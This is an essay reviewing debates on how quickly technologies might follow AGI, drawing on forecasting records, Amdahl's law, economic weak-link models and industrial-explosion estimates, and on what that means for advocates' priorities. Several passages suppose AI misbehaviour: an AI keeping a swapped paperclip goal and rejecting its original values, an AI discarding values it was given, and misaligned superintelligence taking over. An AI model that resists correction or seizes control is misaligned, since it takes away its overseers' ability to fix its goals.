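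Like Simon, others expected machines to take over quickly. In 1964 a group that included the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Johnson a memorandum on automation, known as *The Triple Revolution*. They feared that society would soon no longer need most people to work, and wanted the government to prepare. Free Systems' *The Cybernation Revolution* calls this a cautionary tale, since the mass unemployment never came, but says AI really could be different. Nearly everyone on Gordon and Helmer's automation panel also thought that automation would cause very serious unemployment, and a third expected social upheaval.

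Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, say that most past attempts to forecast AI have not been very effective, but they describe an exception. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line to predict that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The computer Deep Blue beat him that year. Russell and Norvig had thirty years of rising ratings to extend, whereas Simon had no such measure of progress towards machines doing any human job.

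His failure is a good reason to be careful about anyone's date for AGI. It has much less bearing on Dickens's claim that the other technologies would arrive soon *after* AGI, whenever that is. It also doesn't show that AGI will never come, just as machines' failure to translate languages by 1984 didn't show that they never would.

### Ten technologies

A simple calculation shows how much the wording of a claim matters. Suppose ten proposed technologies have the same deadline, and each independently has probability *p* of arriving in time. The expected number of arrivals is 10*p*. The chance that all ten arrive is *p*¹⁰. The chance that none arrives is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

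Fye and colleagues' success rate for long-range forecasts was 14%, *The Year 2000* did a little worse than 50%, and its forecasts about computing and communication reached about 80%. These rates give the following results:

| Chance for each technology | Expected arrivals | At least one | At least six | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1.4 | 78% | 0.1% | about 3 in a billion |
| 50% | 5 | 99.9% | 38% | 0.1% |
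| 80% | 8 | almost 100% | 97% | 11% |

If each of the ten items on the list had a 14% chance of arriving, at least one would probably arrive. Even at 80%, which is as good as forecasters managed in their best field, all ten probably would not. Each would need a probability of over 93% for all ten to be more likely than not. The chance that most of them arrive depends heavily on the rate. It is extremely unlikely at 14%, rather unlikely at 50% and nearly certain at 80%.

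Even the lowest of these success rates supports the claim that at least one proposed technology will arrive, but none is high enough to support the claim that all of them will. titotal is right to reject the second claim, though most of Dickens's advice to animal advocates does not depend on it.

The assumption that the technologies are independent is unrealistic, especially after AGI, because Dickens expects them all to result from a huge increase in the speed of research. The whole list becomes more likely if AI also makes it much easier to build and test machines, but most of it could be late if AI does not.

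Suppose there is an even chance that AI speeds up physical work enormously. If it does, each of the ten technologies has an 80% chance of arriving in time, and if it does not, each has a 20% chance. Each still has a 50% chance overall, and the expected number is still five. But the chance that all ten arrive rises from 0.1% to about 5%, and so does the chance that none arrives. Correlation therefore makes it more likely that everything arrives, and slightly less likely that something does.

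Even if the technologies are closely linked, the chance that all of them arrive can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. If the list includes a diamond-like nanofactory, then by Kokotajlo's own guess the chance that every item arrives is at most about 5%. If any extremely powerful nanofactory counts, the limit rises to about 50%. People who say that all proposed technologies will arrive therefore need to say how closely a machine must match its original description.

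### Whether the rates apply after AGI

Nobody knows how often forecasts about research done by AGI will prove correct, and there are reasons to think the success rate could be higher or lower than for the 1960s forecasts.

The main reason to expect a higher rate is that some of the misses were only late, and faster research could turn some of those into successes. The forecasts Kott and Perconti assessed suggest that lateness was common in their field. They judged that at least 72 of the 81 forecasts (89%) described technologies on which researchers had made significant advances and were still working. That is a loose standard, though, because a field can stay promising for a very long time, as fusion power has done for longer than anyone at RAND expected.

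The main reason to expect a lower success rate for Dickens's list is that it is more ambitious than most of the lists people have graded. Gordon and Helmer's experts mostly predicted extensions of work that had already begun, and Kott and Perconti's forecasts include a laser-guided tank shell. The success rate of such forecasts is weak evidence about self-replicating probes that mine asteroids. Those probes would have fitted better among Kahn and Wiener's ten radical possibilities than among their hundred likely innovations.

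Faster research also wouldn't make some of the failed forecasts come true. One member of a RAND panel expected people to control gravity, and no amount of research will achieve that if the laws of physics don't allow it. Nuclear explosives would move a lot of rock for mining, but very few people want to live near a mine that uses them.

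## How far abundant machine intelligence could remove the constraints

Forecasters in the 1960s were predicting what people would achieve at human speed. How much AGI would speed up the same work depends on why it was slow. AGI could shorten the delays enormously if researchers mostly lacked good ideas and time to think, but it would help much less if they were mostly waiting for experiments, equipment or money. Dickens and titotal disagree about this more than about any other factual question.

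### How hard the technologies are

People who write about life after AGI have thought hard about how capable AI will become, but Denain and Ho (2026) complain in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that almost nobody has estimated how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. Their essay appeared in July in a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, though the views are their own.

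Denain and Ho quote a passage in which Ajeya Cotra goes further than she did in her 80,000 Hours interview. She imagines a vast population of superhuman AIs and expects them to develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two. Denain and Ho find it quite plausible that once AI can do all AI research, it will soon far surpass human experts. But the forecast also assumes that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding such technologies back. They say hardly anyone has checked this assumption, though they don't claim it is false. Some technologies may be inherently harder to develop, as a nuclear weapon probably is compared with an axe, whoever does the work.

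They propose a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it exactly. For example, a self-replicating probe might have to land in another star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AI is like, including how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take, or what resources they would need.

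Exploratory engineering usually leaves out the second step. Drexler worked out what a nanofactory could do, and Denain and Ho would like somebody to estimate how much sooner a large number of AIs would build one, first at human speed and then at 100 times human speed. The only public example they could think of is a solar power system that the physicist Damon Binder designed for an economy full of robots.

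Some people dismiss exploratory engineering as a trick that never works. Denain and Ho answer with two cases in which it did. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of a rocket:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

A rocket that burns nine tenths of its mass ends up moving about 2.3 times as fast as its exhaust. Forty-one years before the first rocket reached space, Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid hydrogen and oxygen would leave the engine fast enough for space travel, but that gunpowder would not. Arthur C. Clarke proposed placing three satellites in fixed positions above the equator to relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world, about 19 years before it happened.

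Denain and Ho admit that they picked these examples to make their point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. Both successes also relied on physics that was already well understood, and neither calculation gave a date. Clarke was right about satellites but wrong about when people would reach other planets. Denain and Ho rightly say that showing a plausible route to a technology is easier than predicting when it will exist, but their third step is to estimate how long the work would take, which brings back much of the difficulty.

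In response to another objection, that nobody can model a superintelligence, Denain and Ho suggest modelling something weaker. If we could show that a billion AIs, each as good as the top human experts, would build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter AIs could do it too. If we found that the expert-level AIs would fail, a superintelligence might still succeed, but we would know more about which extra abilities it would need.

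### Work that cannot go faster

Dickens's five-year estimate assumes that AI would speed up every part of 500 years of research equally. Suppose instead that a share *s* of the work takes as long as it ever did, while AI does the rest 100 times faster. The number of years needed is then:

500 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/100)

The table gives the results, along with those for AI that is 1,000 times faster than people.

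| Share that cannot go faster | Years at 100 times human speed | Years at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 5.5 |
| 5% | 30 | 25.5 |
| 10% | 54.5 | 50.5 |

If 1% of the work cannot go faster, Dickens's estimate doubles. If 10% cannot, a further tenfold increase in the speed of thought saves only about four years. Computer engineers call this limit *Amdahl's law* and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors when some of its steps must run in order.

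Nobody knows what *s* is for the technologies on Dickens's list, and it is easy to overestimate. If a thousand laboratories each leave a piece of metal in salt water during the same year, the delay is one year, not a thousand. Delays add up only when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Fifty dependent experiments lasting six months each would take 25 years, or 5% of the 500 years.

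AI might then need fewer experiments and might finish each one sooner. If it halved both their number and their length, the 25 years of experiments would shrink to just over six, and the whole programme would take about 11 years instead of 30.

With enough robots, AI could also start several possible next experiments before the first one finished. But if each result left ten promising options, it would have to prepare 100 combinations to get two steps ahead and 1,000 to get three steps ahead. This would save some time at first, but there would soon be too many combinations to prepare.

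In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect high-quality simulations to replace many physical experiments in fields such as biochemistry, materials science and robotics. They point to AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind AI system that scientists have used to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Determining them by experiment alone might have taken millions of years of researchers' time.

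AlphaFold succeeded by learning from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Diamond-like nanomachines have no comparable collection of data, and the simulations of germanium tips gave conflicting results. Better simulations might have resolved the conflict, but researchers would still have needed a reason to trust them.

Dario Amodei discussed the same problem in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he asked what limits the returns to intelligence. He gave five answers:

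- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals take time to grow, however clever the experimenter is.
- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but they need measurements to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* Some systems are so chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- *Human constraints.* Laws, clinical trials and habits can delay a technology that already works.
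- *Physical laws.* Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, with only the physical laws being absolute. It might invent a laboratory test that replaces a slow experiment on live animals, or build an instrument that collects the missing data. This is a good reason not to treat *s* as fixed, since a delay that looks unavoidable in the first year may be avoidable by the fifth.

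Still, he forecast only a tenfold speed-up for biology. In the formula, AI that thinks 100 times faster produces a tenfold speed-up overall when *s* is about 9%. If other fields also sped up tenfold, 500 years of research would take 50.

### Weak links

Economists make a similar argument about whole economies. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, illustrates it with the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Cold weather had made the shuttle's rubber seals brittle, and when they leaked, the shuttle exploded, even though thousands of other parts were sound. The economist Michael Kremer drew on the disaster in developing a theory of production in which one bad component can ruin the whole product.

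Charles Jones of Stanford University applies the idea to AI. In the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that a person's pocket now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as in the early 1970s, yet average American income has kept growing by about 2% a year. Other weak links limited growth, so making computing almost free did not make everything else plentiful.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put this into a formula. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *c* of all costs, and nothing else changes. Total output is then multiplied by:

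1/(1 − *c*), raised to the power σ/(1 − σ)

σ measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ were 1, doing a single task infinitely well would make total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes every task essential. The next table shows how much output would rise if software became free and unlimited, and how much it would rise if all cognitive work did.

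| σ | Software (2% of costs) | Cognitive work (one third of costs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(1 − *c*), which is Amdahl's law for a machine that does its share of the work instantly. The economists' argument is therefore very closely related to the argument about slow experiments.

A gain of 19% from infinite thinking seems surprisingly small, largely because the calculation assumes that the other two thirds of the economy stay the same. But people who lost office jobs could move into construction or nursing, and AI could operate machines that do physical work. Binder estimates that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other nineteen tasks could all do the remaining one.

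Jones and Tonetti drop the assumption in their longer simulations, where machines take over more tasks each year and the extra output pays for research that speeds up the takeover. The results vary enormously with how fast machines improve:

- If AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950, the average income in 2060 is only 13% above the old trend.
- If machines everywhere improve as quickly as computers have, growth is close to 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person.

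Income cannot become infinite. The model puts no limit on land or energy, so it stops being realistic some time before that date.

Jones's newer slides, from May 2026, raise the second growth rate to 13% by 2040. He thinks growth could explode, "but slowly". Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, expects automation to come earlier than in any of his scenarios, and so predicts at least 30% instead in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the gap between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links.

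We therefore can't use the simulations to predict how fast AGI would automate the remaining tasks, because the speed of automation is largely an input. The economists base it on rough historical estimates. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period, and they call this measurement "heroic".

AGI would also remove some of the weak links that economists describe. Jones observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AGI could by definition make those decisions too. It would not automatically strengthen the physical links, such as machinery, materials and energy, or the legal and political ones.

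GDP is an imperfect guide to the technologies on Dickens's list. Denain and Ho point out that even if AGI raised world GDP 100-fold, we could not infer from this whether anyone could upload a brain. Limits on GDP also need not limit these technologies. If people go on wanting human babysitters, for example, that may hold back GDP without preventing anyone from building a Dyson swarm.

Weak links limit AI's harms less than its benefits. Jones argues that most of them must disappear before the largest benefits arrive, whereas a criminal who used AI to break into the financial system would need to damage only one. Someone can therefore expect AI's benefits to arrive slowly and still worry about sudden disasters.

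### Machines that build machines

The strongest reply to these constraints is that AI could manufacture whatever is scarce. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine counterarguments to very fast growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted, partly because of possible physical bottlenecks. Several people have since tried to calculate how much those bottlenecks would limit growth.

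Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI able to do any remote job could also control robots, as human operators have controlled machines from a distance since the late 1940s. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

Binder then uses American government tables that show what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment, because extra machines are little use without workers to run them. Binder calculates that if factories could make the workers too, an economy could double its physical output about once a year if it reinvested everything, or every 20 months if it reinvested half. The estimate requires no new science or technology beyond AGI, but the AGI must be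 good and cheap enough to replace almost every worker.

The doubling would not begin at once, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. He thinks the eventual pace would be faster than his tables suggest, because AI would improve on the methods of 2017. But on these figures, the world five years after AGI would have a great many robots and perhaps twice its present output. Reaching an economy 100 times larger, in which a Mars programme would cost almost nothing by comparison, would take nearly seven doublings.

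Binder dismisses a few years of slow adoption as negligible, given that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is fair if the question is whether an industrial explosion will eventually happen, but a delay of a few years could easily ruin a forecast about the first five years after AGI. The EA Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that such growth was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was.

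Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that rate, it would reach about 16 million a year in five years. But Epoch AI warns that the trend starts from a tiny and unusual base. Production of ordinary robotic arms was doubling only every eight years. People still run all these robot factories, so the figures cannot show what AGI would do with the factories.

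In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a longer sequence in which AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and eventually nanotechnology replaces the robots. They think robot factories could copy themselves about once a year at first, and that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled.

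If every doubling halved the time needed for the next, growth that began at one doubling a year would reach its physical limits within about two years. If it took five doublings to halve the time, reaching them could take up to ten years. Davidson and Hadshar base their rule for this acceleration on how costs have fallen with experience in existing industries, and it might not hold for an industry that changes this fast. For the nanotechnology stage, they rely partly on comparisons with living things, which Denain and Ho consider weak evidence. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly, but they can reproduce without manufacturing anything like computer chips.

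One reader objected that solar power would limit how fast the factories could multiply, because a panel must produce as much energy as it took to make, which takes today's panels about a year. Binder examines this limit in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* and shortens the time by designing a panel to last one year instead of 25. The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which machines would unroll across the ground and fasten with steel staples. The whole system, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would produce the energy used to make it in about ten days.

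When Binder also counts the energy and time needed to build the factories and the delays in moving materials, the shortest possible doubling time is between about ten days and a month, depending on the design. This assumes abundant robots, well-coordinated supply chains and perovskite tandem solar cells, which nobody yet makes on a large scale. Known reserves of caesium, one of the cells' ingredients, would run out after a few doublings of the world's present power supply, although Binder thinks engineers could design cells without caesium.

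The result is an upper limit on growth rather than a forecast, because other industries might take longer to copy themselves than the power system does. By Binder's figures, an automated economy using present methods and running its factories at emergency rates could double in about seven months. Free energy would shorten that only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow a more advanced economy much, but he is less sure about robots and computer chips, which need long supply chains.

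Even nanotechnology would not remove the limit entirely. Binder estimates that a nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across the country would still need weeks to double. It might double in several days if it did everything locally.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, combined a 1980s design for self-replicating probes with a plan for taking planets apart. They calculated that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to start colonising the entire reachable universe, and proposed collecting this energy with a Dyson swarm made from Mercury.

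*Eternity in Six Hours* makes fairly modest assumptions about materials. In a talk, *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong assumed that half of Mercury's mass was usable, enough for a shell about half a millimetre thick, made mostly of mirrors. According to a reader's summary, *What are the claims/arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, the paper assumes that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful energy and that the launchers waste half the energy they receive.

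Armstrong and Sandberg make the bold assumption that machines could mine a planet and build the collectors with little human help. They acknowledge that the plan depends on "certain technological assumptions, such as improved automation" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2014, *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*). This helps Dickens's argument, since AGI might well provide that automation.

The timetable gives Dickens less support. The calculation puts the time needed to dismantle Mercury at 31 years and 85 days, according to a blog that discussed it (Interweave Consulting, 2015). That covers only construction, after somebody has designed the machines and sent the first of them there. Better machines might work faster, but faster thinking alone would not speed up the digging. This does not directly contradict Dickens, because his five-year figure was for nanotechnology and probes, not Dyson spheres.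 Even so, a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take more than eight years to reach the nearest star and begin copying itself there.

### What present AI has done

None of the AI systems of 2026 is AGI, but their work suggests which constraints AI removes first. Binder notes that these systems have begun to produce original proofs for old open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. He also says his attempts to automate his own job have failed. In robotics, he mentions robots that can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

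The mathematical results are good evidence that AI can do original work when it does not have to wait for anything. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can find a mistake without building a laboratory. The results are much weaker evidence about nanotechnology, where someone must still build the machine even if the argument for it is correct. The laundry-folding result shows that robots are improving, but at a task people can already do. We cannot get a value for *s* from either result.

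In jobs that combine several kinds of work, the tasks AI cannot yet do are weak links, but they may not remain so. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than before, with higher pay, since they do much more than read scans. This supports the weak-links argument for AI that can do only part of a job. AGI could do practically all of the cognitive part, so radiologists' current numbers and pay are weak evidence of what would happen to them after it arrived.

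Binder's solar design is a small example of what AI can and cannot yet speed up. He developed it with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and used a later version to work out the lightest factory for each of the 36 processes involved. Without AI, this would probably have taken one person much longer. But nobody has built the system, and Binder says the biggest open assumption about its battery storage is that the catalyst will last a year. Researchers have so far shown only that it lasts hundreds of hours. AI might suggest a better catalyst or a test that ages this one artificially. Otherwise, somebody will have to run the battery for a year to find out whether the catalyst lasts.

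## When an unfamiliar future changes what to do now

People have to choose what to work on before anyone knows how much of the work behind these technologies AGI could speed up. Leong's comment under Dickens's post suggests that this choice may depend less on the forecast than Dickens assumes. Leong says that getting from a weird future to different priorities takes an extra step, since the future might be weird in some "orthogonal" way that has no bearing on advocates' work.

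### When the ranking changes

The prospect of an unfamiliar future changes someone's priorities only if it helps or harms some of their available options more than others, by enough to make a different option the best. If a transformed world would make every option half as valuable, or equally worthless, the prospect of it wouldn't change which option is best now.

Suppose a charity can afford one of two projects. Project A does 10 units of good if the future stays ordinary and none if AI transforms the world. Project B does 1 unit of good in an ordinary future and 4 in a transformed one. If the chance of transformation is *p*, their expected values are:

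A: 10(1 − *p*)

B: (1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 1 + 3*p*

B is better only if *p* is more than 9/13, or about 69%. Someone who thinks a transformed future is as likely as an ordinary one should still choose A, which is then worth 5 units, compared with 2.5 for B. Two people who put the chance at 10% and 60% should both choose A, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

For comparison, in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three. At exactly one in three, B would have to do more than 18 units of good in the transformed future to beat A.

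The example also assumes that B's effect in the transformed future would be good. If B is as likely to do 4 units of harm as 4 units of good, its expected value in that future is zero, and B is never the better choice. The table shows how quickly doubt about whether B would do good or harm increases the probability of a transformed future needed to favor B.

| Chance that B helps rather than harms | B's expected value in a transformed future | Chance of transformation needed for B to win |
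|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 69% |
| 75% | 2 | 82% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 92% |
| 50% | 0 | B never wins |

Counting A as worth nothing in a transformed future may undervalue it, because A could do good before the transformation arrives. If A does 1 unit of good a year for ten years and the transformation comes after five, A has already done 5 units, and B cannot do better at any probability.

But a movement can run more than one project. If many people already work on A, an extra team might add only 2 units there instead of 10. That team should choose B once the chance of transformation passes 20%. So a forecast can be a good reason for some people, but not everyone, to change their work.

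### Influence in less strange futures

James Özden, who comments as JamesÖz, thinks that almost nothing advocates could do now would make a predictable difference in a very strange future. He imagined AI companies replacing governments, or people sending digital copies of themselves across the universe, and asked how advocates could predictably affect such a world. An AI might notice that campaigners had influenced its values and discard those values, or it might work out for itself that factory farming is cruel and inefficient. Özden concluded that advocates make most of their difference in worlds that change less, or later.

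If he is right, the probability of transformation doesn't affect what to do now. Someone could be 95% sure of Dickens's future and still plan for the other 5%. In the same way, a shopkeeper who expects a war but can't influence it or its effect on the shop still orders stock for peacetime.

Dickens disputed the claim that an AI would discard its values. He cited the *orthogonality thesis*, the idea that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Suppose somebody changes an AI's goal at the last minute to making as many paperclips as possible. The AI might realise that its makers never intended this, but it would keep the new goal because restoring its old values would mean fewer paperclips. This is a good answer for an AI that already has settled goals, but it doesn't show that people can give an AI the goals they intend, and Dickens thinks they are very far from knowing how.

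He also argued that a likely outcome can still be worth making more likely. Even if an aligned superintelligence had a 90% chance of caring about animals on its own, raising that to 91% could be worthwhile. In the example, raising the probability of an outcome worth 400 units by one percentage point is worth 4 units, as much as project B. Özden could accept the arithmetic and still doubt that anyone can tell which project would add the percentage point. He supported research into the question but was somewhat pessimistic about how often it would produce advice people could act on.

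The two disagree less than they seem to. Dickens sees value in planning for worlds without AGI. He concedes that people can reasonably continue traditional campaigns if they find AI too unpredictable to plan around or expect AGI to be a long way off, and he thinks people who want to influence AGI should work on it. He rejects projects that pay off only if AGI arrives and the rest of society stays the same. Those projects could still be the best choice, but only for someone who thinks that combination is fairly likely, or likely to last many years.

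### Effects that last

Özden's argument is less convincing if something people do now would survive the transformation. Many people doubt that anything would, because the effects of most actions seem to "wash out" over time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill answers that an effect can escape this if it meets three conditions:

- It could easily have failed to happen.
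- It can be expected to last for a meaningful share of civilisation's future.
- It predictably makes that future better or worse.

The usual word for this is *lock-in*, which suggests a state that society can never leave. MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the future becomes locked in when people could not have predicted its long-run outcome beforehand, but far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. The feature can still change. For example, if one country came to dominate the world, its government might change greatly over a thousand years, but the world could still be on a different course from the one another country would have set.

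There are few historical examples of such lasting effects, but MacAskill thinks this is weak evidence about the future, because events could be unpredictable for a long time and then settle, as a roulette ball does. Rulers have lost control of events because they died, because their successors wanted different things, and because rivals or new inventions upset their plans. AGI could remove several of these causes. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of robot police and soldiers, and store copies of it in several places. The government could occasionally reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals.

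The government would not need all of this at the start. If it could make itself secure for ten years, it might use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then for forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He is not confident that any of these events will occur, but he guesses that what happens this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be. He expects most of that reduction to come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

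He also argues that people who believe effects wash out are often inconsistent, because they make an exception for preventing an AI takeover. An AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks this would be worse in the long run is already comparing two distant civilisations, which the wash-out view was supposed to rule out.

MacAskill expects that people who can rewrite their own preferences, or design their successors, may fix their values for good, but a reader replied that these abilities would make society less stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that MacAskill conflates an immortal power taking over the world and forbidding change with competition gradually making the "fittest" values the most common. The distinction matters for present priorities because competition might lead to the same lasting values whatever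 anyone did beforehand.

The mechanisms also need different technologies. A constitution enforced by AGI requires robots and an AGI that reliably pursues the goals its makers chose, but not nanotechnology. Permanent ownership of other stars requires spacecraft that can reach them and build an industry there. Someone who shares titotal's doubts about Dickens's list can therefore dismiss permanent ownership of stars and still worry about a constitution enforced by AGI.

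Lasting effects could greatly change the calculation. If B's influence survived and was worth 900 units in the transformed future instead of 4, B would be the better choice whenever the chance of transformation was above about 1%. But a lasting mistake would do as much harm as a success would do good, so people need to be much surer that their influence would be good.

### Challenges that cannot wait for better AI

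Some important work may still be better left until later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the view that only alignment is worth working on now. On this view, if alignment fails, misaligned superintelligence takes over and no other preparation matters, while if it succeeds, people can ask aligned superintelligence to solve everything else.

They agree that some work can wait. For example, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand helps patients only until AI can search much faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, one of the most startling items on Dickens's list, because they expect it to come late. They would like a few people to become experts on it, but would mostly leave it to later AI.

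They give four main reasons why other preparations should start early:

- *Some dangers come first.* People might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country. Nobody could then ask a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the same people would control it.
- *Some opportunities close.* Governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has gone almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
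- *Some work takes years.* Superintelligence might not make treaty negotiations much faster. Politicians also serve fixed terms, so whoever holds office when the explosion starts may make the most important decisions.
- *Some bargains require ignorance.* The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of having all of it. Whoever had already won would have no reason to share.

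All four depend on people still making the important decisions and having little time to make them. At ten times its actual pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within a day.

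This is a good argument for starting early on certain problems, but it doesn't show that any particular project would solve them. A country might sign a treaty before anyone can mine the asteroids, then ignore it once it can mine them alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that a promise to share power would be very hard to make credible, though AI might help.

The point about drugs also applies to ordinary charity work. If AGI is likely within ten years, a research programme that needs fifteen is a poor choice, even for someone who thinks we can't influence the distant future. A project that helps somebody next year is much less exposed to this problem.

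### Cluelessness and unawareness

So far we have assumed that someone could estimate B's value in a transformed future, even if badly. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks what to do when even a rough estimate seems out of reach.

She begins with somebody who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. Everything those children do is then a consequence of the good deed, which might even lead to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Such effects don't reliably cancel out. If they are independent, the same size, and equally likely to be good or bad, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of their number.

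But leaving her at the kerb might do the same, by an equally plausible story. Greaves argues that we should give the two stories equal probability, so they don't affect the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. She calls this *simple* cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. It matches the case in the earlier example where B has an expected value of zero in the transformed future and A always wins.

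In *complex* cluelessness, there are real reasons to expect better unforeseen effects from each option, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Each child it saves adds to the population and may have children later, and lower child mortality also affects how many children other people have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and the population effects could outweigh the benefit to the child. Unlike the dictator stories, these arguments don't mirror each other, so we have no reason to treat them as evenly balanced.

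One response is to use a range of estimates instead of a single one. Suppose the chance of transformation is 80%, and reasonable estimates of B's value in that future run from −2 to 4. A is then worth 2 units overall, and B is worth between −1.4 and 3.4. Greaves compares several rules for such cases. A liberal rule permits an option unless some other option beats it on every estimate, so it permits both projects. A restrictive rule forbids an option if another beats it on any estimate, so it permits neither. A third rule leaves it indeterminate which of the two is permissible. She also allows that a sceptic may be right that a rational person should just settle on a probability and act on it.

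*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes the reassuring half of her view. It argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than she believes.

Dickens and MacAskill are both well informed and share most of a forecast, yet they recommend nearly opposite actions, which is an example of complex cluelessness. Both expect AI to change the world very quickly. Dickens wants a pause in its development. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to slow the most chaotic period, but one method they suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is to speed up some AI research now, leaving less room for sudden improvement later.

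Anthony DiGiovanni develops a more radical version of the problem in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). He argues that we cannot conceive of many relevant futures, so the usual method of calculating expected value is poorly suited to decisions that depend on them. He calls this *unawareness*, and includes futures we picture too vaguely to evaluate. titotal's unforeseen technologies are an example. People in 1965 could not assign a probability to a social media company because nobody had thought of one.

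DiGiovanni's 2026 summary, also called *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action for the sake of everyone it affects, we need reason to expect that an ideal reasoner who could weigh all its consequences would prefer it too.
2. If we understand the consequences too vaguely, we cannot say what such a reasoner would prefer.
3. We do understand them that vaguely, for every pair of actions.

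He concludes that we never have an impartial reason to prefer one action to another. Other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, would still count.

In response to the objection that unknown benefits and harms cancel out, DiGiovanni argues that an exact balance is implausible, because each new consideration we discover should change our view of the ones we haven't discovered. That seems right, but a slight imbalance would not outweigh a large and well-understood benefit, so he also has to show that the imbalance could be large. He points out that superintelligence would bring mechanisms nobody has studied, and that altruists have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions.

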